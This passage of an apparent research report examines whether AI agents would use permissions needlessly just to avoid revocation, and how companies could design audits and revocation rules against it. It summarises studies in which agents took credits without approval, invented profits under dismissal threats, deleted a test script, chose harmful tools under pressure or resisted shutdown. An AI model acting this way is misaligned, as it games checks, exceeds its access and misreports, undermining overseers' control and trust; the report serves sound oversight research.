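The experiment suggests that an agent could learn to make what look like retention uses without understanding revocation. Suppose its instructions list when each permission was last used, and its training tasks happen to need the permissions with old dates. The agent could learn to use a permission when it sees an old date. After deployment, it would renew permissions just before they lapsed, and anyone reading the log might conclude that it was trying to keep them.

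### When the benefit comes in a later episode

All these rewards arrive within one episode, a single attempt at a task that starts from a fixed situation and ends with a score. The benefit of a retention use comes later. The finance agent runs its query on day 89 and benefits on day 92, probably in a different session.

Ordinary training would discourage such a query. The chemistry agents and the agents in *Spurious Tool Use* attempted each question several times, and training reinforced whatever the better-scoring attempts did. If every episode begins with a full set of permissions, a retention use can't raise an attempt's score, and it may lower the score if calls take time or incur a penalty.

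To teach retention, training would have to carry changes in permissions over between episodes, so that a permission left unused in the first was missing in the second. It would also have to credit the earlier query for the later success. Developers could arrange this by treating three months of simulated work as one long episode, or by scoring an agent on its results across many tasks. Either is plausible for agents that companies want to run for months, though developers would also have to simulate the revocation rule.

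Developers might also create a link between episodes by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this risk in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in the situations it faces. Their basic test is a simple game in which one choice scores more now but makes the next round worse. A learner that cares only about the current round should always make that choice. Running a needless query is like making the other choice, since it accepts a small loss now to prevent a bigger one later.

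Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. Adding it could make learners behave as though they cared about later rounds, even though each learner's own training still rewarded only the current round. The copying step compared scores over a longer period, during which learners that had made the patient choice benefited from it. Moving learners between environments reduced the effect, because each one then faced the consequences of another's choices instead of its own.

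The same thing could happen with permissions. Suppose a query takes 1 point off an agent's score but saves it from losing 20 points in the next episode to get a permission re-granted. Training on single episodes counts only the 1-point loss. But if a developer trains ten versions of the agent, runs each for six months and keeps the one with the best total score, the totals also reflect the 20 points, so a version that happens to run such queries has an advantage.

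Other researchers deliberately withhold credit for an action's later benefits. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reward an agent only for the immediate outcome of each action and for an overseer's judgement of whether the action is a good idea for the future. In one of their tests, the agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to block the camera with a box and then push in more. With MONA it pushed in one box, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer did not favour it.

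Under MONA, a successful report on day 92 couldn't reinforce the query on day 89. The query would become more likely only if the overseer approved of it. An overseer might approve, because keeping access to a database that the agent will need in three days looks like good planning. So MONA prevents the agent from learning to use a tool just to keep access when nobody would endorse that use, but not when the overseer considers it sensible. It may also prevent useful long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise.

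### Whether a general habit could carry over

An agent that never encountered a revocation rule in training might still use tools just to keep access to them, if it had learned more generally to satisfy whatever is being measured. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

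A model with this tendency might treat a usage log as another grader, particularly if it learned from its instructions that the log determined its access. This is a guess, because an access log affects only what the agent can do later, and a model strongly influenced by scores on its current work could be indifferent to that.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If so, a narrow habit of renewing permissions would probably not spread far, because few training environments revoke permissions that go unused, but a general tendency to satisfy whatever is being measured could spread through all of them. An agent with that tendency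 could then use tools just to keep access to them the first time it encountered a use-it-or-lose-it rule.

Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but most of it concerns shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The model later trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks 13.9% of the time, while the other did so 0.6% of the time. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

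In one of Thaman's examples, an OpenAI model found a file containing the answers and copied them in two tool calls, while the honest solution took about eight. An agent that has learned to save effort might be more likely to let a permission lapse, because using a tool only to keep access to it adds work now.

### Selection without intent

Even if training taught agents nothing about keeping permissions, a use-it-or-lose-it rule would change which agents have them. Suppose 1,000 agents can read a database, and 100 of them query it every week out of a habit like the ones above. The other 900 query it only when a task requires it, and each has a 0.1% chance of needing it on any day. Over a 90-day window, about 8.6% of the 900, or 78 agents, will need the database, and the rule will revoke access for the rest of the 900.

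The habitual users now make up 56% of the agents with access, up from 10%, though none of them changed its behaviour or knew about the rule. If the other agents had a 1% daily chance of needing the database, the habitual users' share would be only 16%. The distortion is again worst for permissions that agents rarely need.

The habit can then spread if people copy the agents that seem to work best. Suppose that habitual users complete 90% of their tasks because they never lose access, and the others complete 60%. Each quarter, the company creates its next set of agents by copying the current ones in proportion to how many tasks they complete. Then:

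new odds of being a habitual user = old odds × (90% / 60%)

The ratio of habitual users to other agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by half each quarter, so after ten quarters habitual users make up 87% of the agents. Companies don't copy agents by formula, but engineers reuse instructions from an agent that gives them no trouble, and developers often train new models on records of successful work. If those records contain needless queries, the next model may learn to make them too.

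This process depends on differences between agents. If all 1,000 agents run the same model with the same instructions, they will have nearly the same habits, and the rule will mostly select those that happened to get certain tasks. Selection is more likely to matter when many teams write their own instructions, or when a developer chooses between several versions of a model.

The test of intention described earlier would be negative for these agents, because they would keep making their weekly queries even if their access were guaranteed. A developer who wants to avoid selecting for this habit could restore every permission before comparing agents, so that making needless queries doesn't leave an agent with more access than the others.

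## Whether current agents act to keep their access

An agent that has not learned a habit of renewing permissions could still work out for itself that it can use a permission just to avoid losing it. No study has tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from studies of agents that could take extra resources, respond to threats or use more powerful tools than they needed.

Agents don't reliably account for limits on their own resources. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.8 searches per question with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100. It didn't search more just to use up its budget. But this was a standard agent that didn't track its remaining budget, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it could see a deadline approaching.

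### Shortcuts to quota, money and memory

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models on seven office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. Three of the shortcuts would give the agent something similar to extra access:

- **Quota:** The agent must submit a job to a GPU cluster before a deadline. It can use its assigned account and request more quota, or submit the job under an account with higher privileges.
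- **Budget:** A team is running out of cloud credits, and its customers will soon notice. The agent can adjust the team's services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.
- **Session memory:** The agent answers support tickets and must pass unfinished business to the next shift. It can use the approved queue, or hide notes for its own future sessions.

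Each task came in eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software graded most runs by the final state of the files and services, not by the agent's account of its actions.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 66.3% of these cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Most cases came from three tasks, including the budget task. The quota task, the memory task and two others produced a total of only 13 cases in 960 runs, so agents very rarely borrowed a more powerful account or left themselves hidden notes.

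The versions of the tasks reveal more than the overall rate. The counts below follow from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
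| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The comparison between the two permitted versions is the most relevant here, because an agent that uses a permission in order to keep it normally breaks no explicit rule. Agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that agents respond to whether an action is useful as well as to whether it is allowed.

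Blocking the official route had the largest effect, an increase of 15.7 points. In one blocked version of the budget task, the team was still 500 credits short after the agent had tried every authorised option. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort out the transfer later.

No version combined a permitted shortcut with a blocked official route, which is roughly what an agent faces when its permission is about to lapse and it has no way to ask for an extension. The 5.1% figure may therefore be too low as an estimate for retention uses. It may instead be too high, because most of these shortcuts helped with the current task, while a retention use helps with a later one. The tasks were short, and the agents had no long-running memory.

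A small follow-up suggests that agents take fewer shortcuts when they have an acceptable alternative. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave the two Gemini models the three worst tasks again with the official route blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the models could instead complete the task by reporting the problem, the number fell to 4. A reminder to report problems and not break policy worked equally well.

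### Working to stay above a threshold

Under an idle window, an agent keeps a permission only if its own record of use meets a standard. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave agents a similar standard, but they risked termination rather than the loss of a permission. Seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer, each working through ten tasks in one long conversation and seeing its test results as it went. In half of the runs, the instructions warned that the agent would be terminated if its final pass rate was below 70%.

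Claude Opus 4.6 often checked its pass rate after finishing a task. In one run it noted a rate of 69% and went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, with the stated goal of getting above 70%. It did this much more often when the instructions contained the threat.

This is the closest recorded behaviour to a retention use that I know of. The agent noticed a rule about its record, saw that it was about to fall short and did extra work to satisfy the rule. But that work had some value because somebody had wanted the earlier tasks done, and a conscientious administrator might have gone back to them anyway, whereas the payroll query on day 89 has no value apart from resetting the count. The rule was also in the agent's instructions, while warnings about unused permissions usually go to people.

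Power-seeking was rare overall in the experiment. Azarm and colleagues define it as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. An AI judge flagged it in 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.82%), and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags. The threat didn't raise the rate, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with no threat or other warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it kept starting later tasks in the queue without being asked, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking.

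The 1.82% excludes some unnecessary uses of administrator rights, because Azarm and colleagues adjusted the judge not to flag them where they were standard practice. That makes sense in a study of power-seeking, but an agent that routinely runs commands as an administrator unnecessarily would still keep its administrator rights active in a usage log.

The rate of specification gaming may be a better guide, since using access only to keep it is a form of specification gaming. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini gamed their tasks at average rates of between 8% and 9%. In one case, GPT-5.2 struggled to configure a server and then deleted the test script. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate, but it never opened the test files and gave up on hard tasks before learning how the tests worked. Similarly, an agent that never read the access policy would not use its access just to keep it, because it would not have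 learned that unused access is revoked.

### Threats to the agent itself

Studies that used more dramatic threats have reported much higher rates of misbehaviour. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a company's accounts and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four models reported accurately in two profitable years. In the last of three bad years, three models invented a profit in 80% of runs and the fourth did so in 40%. Each model had only five runs. The threat was also the same in every year, so comparing good and bad years doesn't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of having bad news to report.

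Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas in which an AI could either accept its own shutdown or do something harmful to prevent it. Each model had to write one answer for the user and another giving "inner thoughts" that supposedly nobody else would see. GPT-5 Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its private ones. Asking an AI that faces destruction for its secret thoughts is close to asking for a short story, and humans come to harm in many stories on that theme. The private answers may reflect those stories, though they could also be sincere.

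*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) had agents act through simulated tools instead. An agent could try to finish its task with a safe tool, which kept returning errors, or with a harmful one that the instructions warned it not to use. The researchers applied six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time and resources, the prospect of more power, and threats to the agent's survival. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for choosing the harmful tool reached 79% under pressure.

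All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, so the results aren't evidence that survival is a special motive. An agent that breaks the rules to meet a deadline may have no particular interest in keeping its access. The more relevant finding is that the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent names, even though the descriptions still carried the same warnings. A routine database query already looks innocent, so an agent's refusal to take openly harmful actions is weak evidence that it would refuse to run one.

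Critics doubt that such studies reveal a wish to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) re-examined a test in which models had to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing an assigned task. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed to comply. When the instructions clearly prioritised allowing the shutdown over finishing the task, it complied in all 1,000 trials, even when it was told that a newer model would replace it. It also always complied when the shutdown came after it had finished the task. The researchers conclude that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does.

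A commenter objected that the models had still reasoned in the way people worry about. In the commenter's view, they recognised that staying on would help them finish, but gave explicit instructions more weight.

For permissions, I think the commenter's point matters more, because an agent doesn't need a survival drive to make a retention use. Under the instrumental control incentive described earlier, it needs only a task that depends on the permission. The DeepMind experiment adds a reason to ask which tasks the agent treats as its own, since the models didn't object to stopping once their work was done. The finance agent has a reason to run the query if it treats the report on day 92 as its responsibility, but not if it treats its job as ending with today's invoices.

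In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a situation lead models to do things that people would disapprove of. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings and varied 12 features independently. The large effects of giving the model a goal, or of putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, were nearly always in the expected direction. The effects of threatening to replace or restrict the model were less consistent.

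Whether the action would work made little difference. This is evidence against agents planning retention uses, since the only reason to plan one is that it would work. It also fits poorly with the result in *Instrumental Choices*, where making a permitted shortcut useless almost eliminated its use. Järviniemi and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Their clues about whether an action would work were often subtle, while the threats could run to several paragraphs, and they don't know what the models believed. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents could inspect the files and tools. If this difference explains the results, a visible countdown to revocation should affect agents much more than an easily missed sentence in a policy document.

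The same researchers explain how an experiment can seem to find a survival instinct that isn't there. Suppose a model doesn't misbehave when a scenario threatens it, so the experimenters adjust the details until it does. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour declines. Almost any change might have had that effect, because they had tuned everything else to produce the misbehaviour. UK AISI, the government institute behind the study, adds that finding a behaviour by deliberately searching for it gives little indication of how common it is in ordinary use.

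Newer models could behave differently. The most recent ones in these experiments are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have all since released stronger models. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend in how much strategic considerations mattered as models improved, but the newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Powerful tools when weaker ones would do

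Needless use is much more common than any of these behaviours, and it happens without any threat. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPrivBench, the benchmark of 544 scenarios mentioned at the start. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. Three of its tools make the change through the normal personnel process. Three others also work but have far more power, such as the ability to write directly to the database and skip the checks.

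The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but trying again would work. Yang and colleagues count a violation if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with eight models. They ran it first without help, then with a label on each tool giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, and finally with the labels and an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with a violation. I calculated the original rates for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM from the breakdown by type of risk.

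| Model | Original test | Repeat, no help | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5 | – | – | – |
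| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 8.6 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 |

Most violations followed an error. In the original test, GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson and colleagues also tested three small models with no tool errors. In that test, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with violations in 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first.

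These are needless uses, because the task never required the powerful tool. They aren't evidence of retention uses, because nothing in the benchmark can lapse, and an agent's choice in one scenario doesn't affect which tools it gets in the next. The agents were apparently trying to get past an error. This also differs from the habit, described earlier, of calling tools because training rewarded the call, since the agents had to call some tool to finish.

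Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, though, such choices would preserve powerful permissions by accident. Suppose an agent needlessly uses its administrator tool in 1% of its tasks and does 100 tasks in 90 days. Its chance of using the tool at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. One use restarts the count, so even a well-behaved agent with plenty of work would usually keep a permission it never needs.

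The labels reduced violations by up to 19.3 points. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, produced no reduction, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege. But many agents tried all the ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, which the benchmark doesn't count as a violation. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at some point was 77.2% without labels and 73.0% with them. DeepSeek's share rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. A usage log records any use, however late it comes, so labels alone would have done little to let these permissions lapse. Adding the instruction helped more, reducing Qwen3.5-397B's share to 39.3%.

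Ordinary safety training doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It worked well for that purpose on a small Qwen model, but the model's rate of violations rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training a model to refuse harmful tasks evidently doesn't teach it to use modest tools for acceptable ones.

### An experiment that would test the worry

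None of these studies gave agents a permission that they could keep by using it, partly because use-it-or-lose-it rules are very rare in research systems. Ding and colleagues found mechanisms for granting and checking an agent's permissions, but almost none for withdrawing them dynamically or letting them age. The experiment below is this report's proposal, and nobody has run it.

Each agent would work in a simulated finance department for 60 days, with one session a day and a notebook that carries over between sessions. It would hold 12 permissions, some of which its tasks would require every week, some only once or twice, and some never. The researchers would list in advance which permissions each task requires, so they could count needless uses without guessing at the agent's motives.

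They would then vary three things:

- **The rule:** Permissions lapse after 30 days without use, end on day 30 whether or not the agent has used them, or never end.
- **What the agent knows:** It either learns the rule and sees a countdown for each permission, or gets neither.
- **The re-grant:** Restoring a permission is instant, or takes two simulated days, during which any task that needs it is late.

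Every agent would get the same tasks in the same order. The main count should cover only the first 30 days, while every agent still has all 12 permissions. After that, agents under the usage rule would have fewer permissions left to misuse, which could hide the effect.

Telling an agent about any kind of expiry might make it test its permissions more often. The fixed expiry makes it possible to subtract that effect. Suppose that, under the usage rule, 14% of informed agents and 5% of uninformed ones make a needless use, while under fixed expiry the figures are 7% and 5%. The effect of being able to keep a permission by using it is then:

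(14 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 7 percentage points

An agent whose access expires at a fixed time might also download the payroll data early, much as officials spend a budget before it expires. The researchers should check whether the agent saves the data for a later task, and count those downloads separately.

The experiment should also give agents an honest way to keep a permission, such as telling the administrator that the quarterly report is due soon. An agent that sends this message evidently values its access, but it hasn't corrupted the usage log. A final group of agents would learn the rule and then hear that their own permissions are exempt. This condition applies the test of intention from *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

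| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Informed agents make more needless uses under the usage rule than under fixed expiry | Agents make retention uses |
| The extra uses come late in the window and increase when re-grants are slow | Agents weigh up costs roughly as the break-even model predicts |
| The extra uses disappear when permissions are exempt | Keeping access was the reason for them |
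| Informed agents make more needless uses under both rules, by similar amounts | Mentioning expiry prompts checks, so the worry gains little support |
| Agents send messages instead of making needless uses | An easy honest route removes most of the problem |
| Informed agents behave alike under every rule | The worry is unfounded for these agents and tasks |

The result would depend heavily on how natural the simulation seemed. Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, warn that test environments can be contrived in many ways, and *Model Incrimination* (2026) points out that confusion can produce the same behaviour as a bad motive. The researchers should therefore settle the tasks and wording using only agents that face no revocation rule, and not change them once the comparison begins. Otherwise they might keep adjusting the scenario until an agent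 ran a suspicious query.

Such tests would also need many runs. If 1% of agents make a needless use without the incentive and 3% make one with it, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 760 agents in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Subtracting the effect of fixed expiry would take more agents. A test with 50 agents per group could easily miss a tripling of the rate.

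## Choosing a revocation criterion that needless use cannot easily satisfy

Although nobody has yet run such an experiment, companies already setting access policies for agents can choose a rule that would hold up if agents, or the engineers behind them, tried to keep permissions they didn't need. The break-even condition helps compare the options. In the starting case, a retention use takes 1 minute (c) and is worth 11.9 minutes to a patient agent, because it gives the agent a 60% chance of avoiding a 20-minute re-grant.

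### Requiring more use

Most access systems restart the inactivity count after any single use, so one trivial query keeps an unneeded permission. The obvious fix is to require more uses. If the company required 12 uses every 90 days, an agent with no work that needed the permission would have to spend 12 minutes on queries to keep a permission worth 11.9 minutes to it, so it would let the permission lapse.

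The same threshold also removes almost every permission that agents need only occasionally. An agent that needs the payroll database on 1% of days has a 60% chance of using it at least once in 90 days, but only a 23% chance of using it at least twice and almost no chance of using it 12 times.

This is a problem in strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects change their behaviour to get the result they want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils this way, some parents would soon buy books that nobody read. In the paper's model, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and people then alter their own data whenever they would gain more from a favourable decision than they lose by making the change. A decision-maker who expects this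 can move the threshold to compensate.

Suppose the school wants children from homes that started with at least 50 books, and parents will buy up to 40 more to win a place. If the school requires 90, only families that started with at least 50 can reach the threshold. The school then admits the right children, but many families end up with books they never read.

The 12-use threshold works in the same way. An agent with one real use would add 11 needless ones, while an agent with none would not add 12. The company could tell them apart, but only by making agents with a real need run needless queries. It would also have to know what each permission was worth to its holder. If a re-grant took 40 minutes instead of 20, even an agent with no real use would find it worthwhile to run 12 needless queries.

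### When adapting to a measure is an improvement

Adapting to a rule can be real improvement rather than gaming. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt consider a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who do more of it to get the job also become more skilled. If good engineers merely tend to contribute, the extra work only makes applicants look better. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether contributing causes skill, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that produces real improvement is at least as hard as answering causal questions of this kind.

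An agent's need for a permission leads it to use that permission, but use doesn't create need. Employers want applicants to become more skilled, but no company wants its agents to need the payroll database more, so a revocation rule has no improvement to encourage. An agent could create a real need, for example by calculating staff costs from individual salaries when a summary table would do. The usage log would then accurately reflect the agent's need, but the purpose of least privilege would be defeated.

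A better measure is the share of an agent's uses that its tasks required. The agent can raise this share by making fewer needless calls, which is what the company wants. But the agent could also cheat by splitting one necessary query into ten, so the measure still needs some checking.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a scoring rule can encourage the right kind of effort. Its example is a teacher who sees only test and homework scores. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score. Students do best by cheating if only the test counts, but by studying if both scores count equally, because an hour of study then adds 4 points to the total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3.

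Now suppose an hour of cheating adds 5 points to one score and an hour of copying adds 5 to the other. Two hours split evenly between them add 5 points to each score, while two hours of study add only 4 to each, so no weighting of the scores will make students study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result that a rule can't bring about the intended effort if people can swap it for unwanted effort that scores better.

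If a log records only the agent, the database and the time, an agent can always substitute a needless query on day 89 for real work, because both produce the same entry and the query takes less effort. Requiring evidence that is harder to fake, such as a record that a person assigned the task and that somebody used the result, could prevent this.

### Counting only necessary uses

A company could record the task behind each logged use and have a person or a model decide whether the task required that use, much like the tool-necessity reward in training. Only necessary uses would restart the idle window.

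An engineer can get around this rule most easily, as with that reward, by making the query part of the task. An agent that writes its own subtasks could do the same. The record of tasks therefore has to come from a system that neither the agent nor its engineer can freely edit, such as the finance department's reporting calendar.

Mistakes by the judge mostly affect rarely used permissions. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of real uses, a permission with one real use in the window has a 10% chance of lapsing. With three real uses, the chance is 0.1%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

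### Asking for a reason

The system could instead ask, shortly before a permission lapses, what it is for and when the agent will next need it. The finance agent or its engineer could answer in one line that the quarterly report is due in three days, without exposing anyone's salary. This gives honest holders a way to keep the permissions they need, as rollover did for the Department of Justice's IT money.

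But writing a plausible sentence may take even less effort than running a query, so this criterion could make it easier to keep an unneeded permission. It works only if someone checks the answer, and people who review many requests tend to approve nearly all of them. An answer that names a task and a date is easier to check, both when it is given and afterwards.

The company shouldn't treat every unfulfilled forecast as a lie. In the starting case, an honest agent has a 60% chance of needing the permission within 90 days, so it won't need the permission in 40% of cases. It would be fairer to ask agents for probabilities and compare many of their answers with what happened. About 60% of the permissions that agents rate at 60% should turn out to be necessary. The comparison has to exclude needless uses, or an agent could use a permission just to make its forecast come true.

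### Audits and penalties

Checking a random sample takes less work than checking everything. If the company audits a share q of uses, and each needless use it finds costs the agent a penalty F, the expected cost of a retention use rises from c to c + qF. With c = 1 and F = 50, a retention use stops being worthwhile when

1 + 50q > 11.9

which means q must be above about 22%.

The penalty has to affect the agent's choices. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an incentive has no effect if it doesn't enter the agent's decision problem, however people describe it. A fine in the company's accounts won't change the behavior of a model that never learns of it. A lower training reward could work, as could a penalty for the engineer who scheduled the query.

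Taking away the permission is a weak penalty, because the agent would have lost it anyway. With no other penalty, a retention use succeeds with probability 1 − q and is worthwhile when (1 − q) × 11.9 is more than 1. The company would have to audit about 92% of uses to deter it.

Hospitals face a similar problem with staff who look at patient records without a good reason. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that decides which accesses to inspect and how harshly to punish violations. Harsh punishment also hurts the hospital, because fearful staff are less productive. Similarly, engineers who feared a penalty might tell their AI agents to avoid queries that the work required.

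Blocki and colleagues assume that the hospital commits to its audit policy in advance and that staff may know it. The commitment matters because audits that deter violations find few of them, and so look like a waste of time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with one AI system that solves tasks and another that decides whether to audit it. In equilibrium, the audit rate equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the penalty for getting caught, while the rate of misbehaviour depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards.

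Raising the penalty for needless use of a permission may not make such use less common, because the audit team may respond by auditing less. Suppose each audit takes 10 minutes of staff time, and the team values catching a needless use at 100 minutes. In equilibrium, 10% of uses are needless. Doubling the penalty from 50 to 100 halves the audit rate, from about 22% to 11%, but leaves the share of needless uses at 10%. A company can avoid this by keeping the audit rate fixed at, say, 25%, even when the audits find nothing.

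Agarwal and colleagues kept the auditor alert in another way, by adjusting both systems' rewards throughout training. In a small coding system, this reduced made-up answers by as much as 52%. Nobody has tried it on needless permission use.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only 70% of needless uses, the required audit rate rises from 22% to 31%. If they also flag 5% of real uses as needless, each real use then carries an expected penalty of about 0.8 minutes, nearly as much as the query itself. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives efficient audit policies, leaves noisy or partial checks as an open problem.

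The company can save a lot of work by auditing only rarely used permissions. Suppose its agents make 10,000 uses in 90 days and each takes five minutes to review. Auditing 22% of them would take 183 hours. But most of those uses don't affect whether a permission is kept, because other uses in the same window would have kept it. Suppose 300 permissions had fewer than 12 uses each, with an average of two. Auditing every use of 22% of these permissions would take only 11 hours. An agent could avoid the audit by making 12 uses, but that would take more effort than the permission is worth. The company uses the 12-use threshold to choose which permissions to audit, not which to revoke, so an honest agent with one real use keeps its access.

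### Hiding or randomising the rule

Google tried to prevent gaming by not announcing how long Android waits before it resets an app's permissions. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable, because details leak and people can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system. Campaigners tried to reconstruct its secret formula from data that the public donated.

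Secrecy can also make the decisions worse. In the school example, the rule worked when everybody knew the threshold was 90 books. Suppose parents instead think it is 85. Every family that starts with 50 to 84 books stops at 85, and the school rejects all of them, along with those that already had 85 to 89. Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in errors the "price of opacity". It can be negative, but in their experiments, including one with real loan data, it was sometimes large. Applicants with few social connections suffered more, presumably because they had fewer people to learn from. New teams in a company might be at the same disadvantage.

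People can also learn from old rules. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyses people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In that setting, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case bound on the decision-maker's mistakes.

A random idle window could increase needless use. If an agent knows that the window is between 30 and 150 days, it can avoid revocation by assuming 30. The break-even cost for a 30-day window is 5.2, so the query is still worthwhile, and the agent runs it three times as often as it would under a known 90-day window. An engineer's weekly script would prevent revocation under any window in that range.

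Randomizing the decision rule itself can also help. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best random rule resists gaming better than the best fixed one. But a random rule produces some decisions that the decision-maker knows are probably wrong, and *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) weighs that loss against the reduction in gaming. For permissions, this would mean sometimes revoking access that an agent plainly needs. Random audits avoid most of this loss because the company randomizes only what it checks.

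### Easier re-grants

A company can also make lost permissions quicker to regain. In the starting case, using a permission just to keep it stops being worthwhile once a re-grant takes less than about 1.7 minutes. Faster re-grants also help honest agents that lose a permission by mistake.

An attacker who takes over the agent can also request a re-grant. If the system approves every request within seconds, revoking the permission achieves very little. Re-grants need to be easy to get when the agent has a real task and hard otherwise.

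Some hospitals use a practice called "break the glass", which Blocki and colleagues mention. Staff can override an access rule in an emergency without waiting for approval, and the hospital reviews the override later. This suits actions that do limited damage before the review, such as reading an ordinary document, but not large payments.

The burden also depends on what the agent can do after a refusal. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested coding agents whose approval to publish software disappeared without warning just before they published. In 11 of the 12 cases where the system blocked publication, three leading models instead published to a test area they had separate permission to use. The instructions had named this alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents would find one for themselves. But an agent with useful work to do while it waits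 has less reason to protect every permission.

### Granting access for one task

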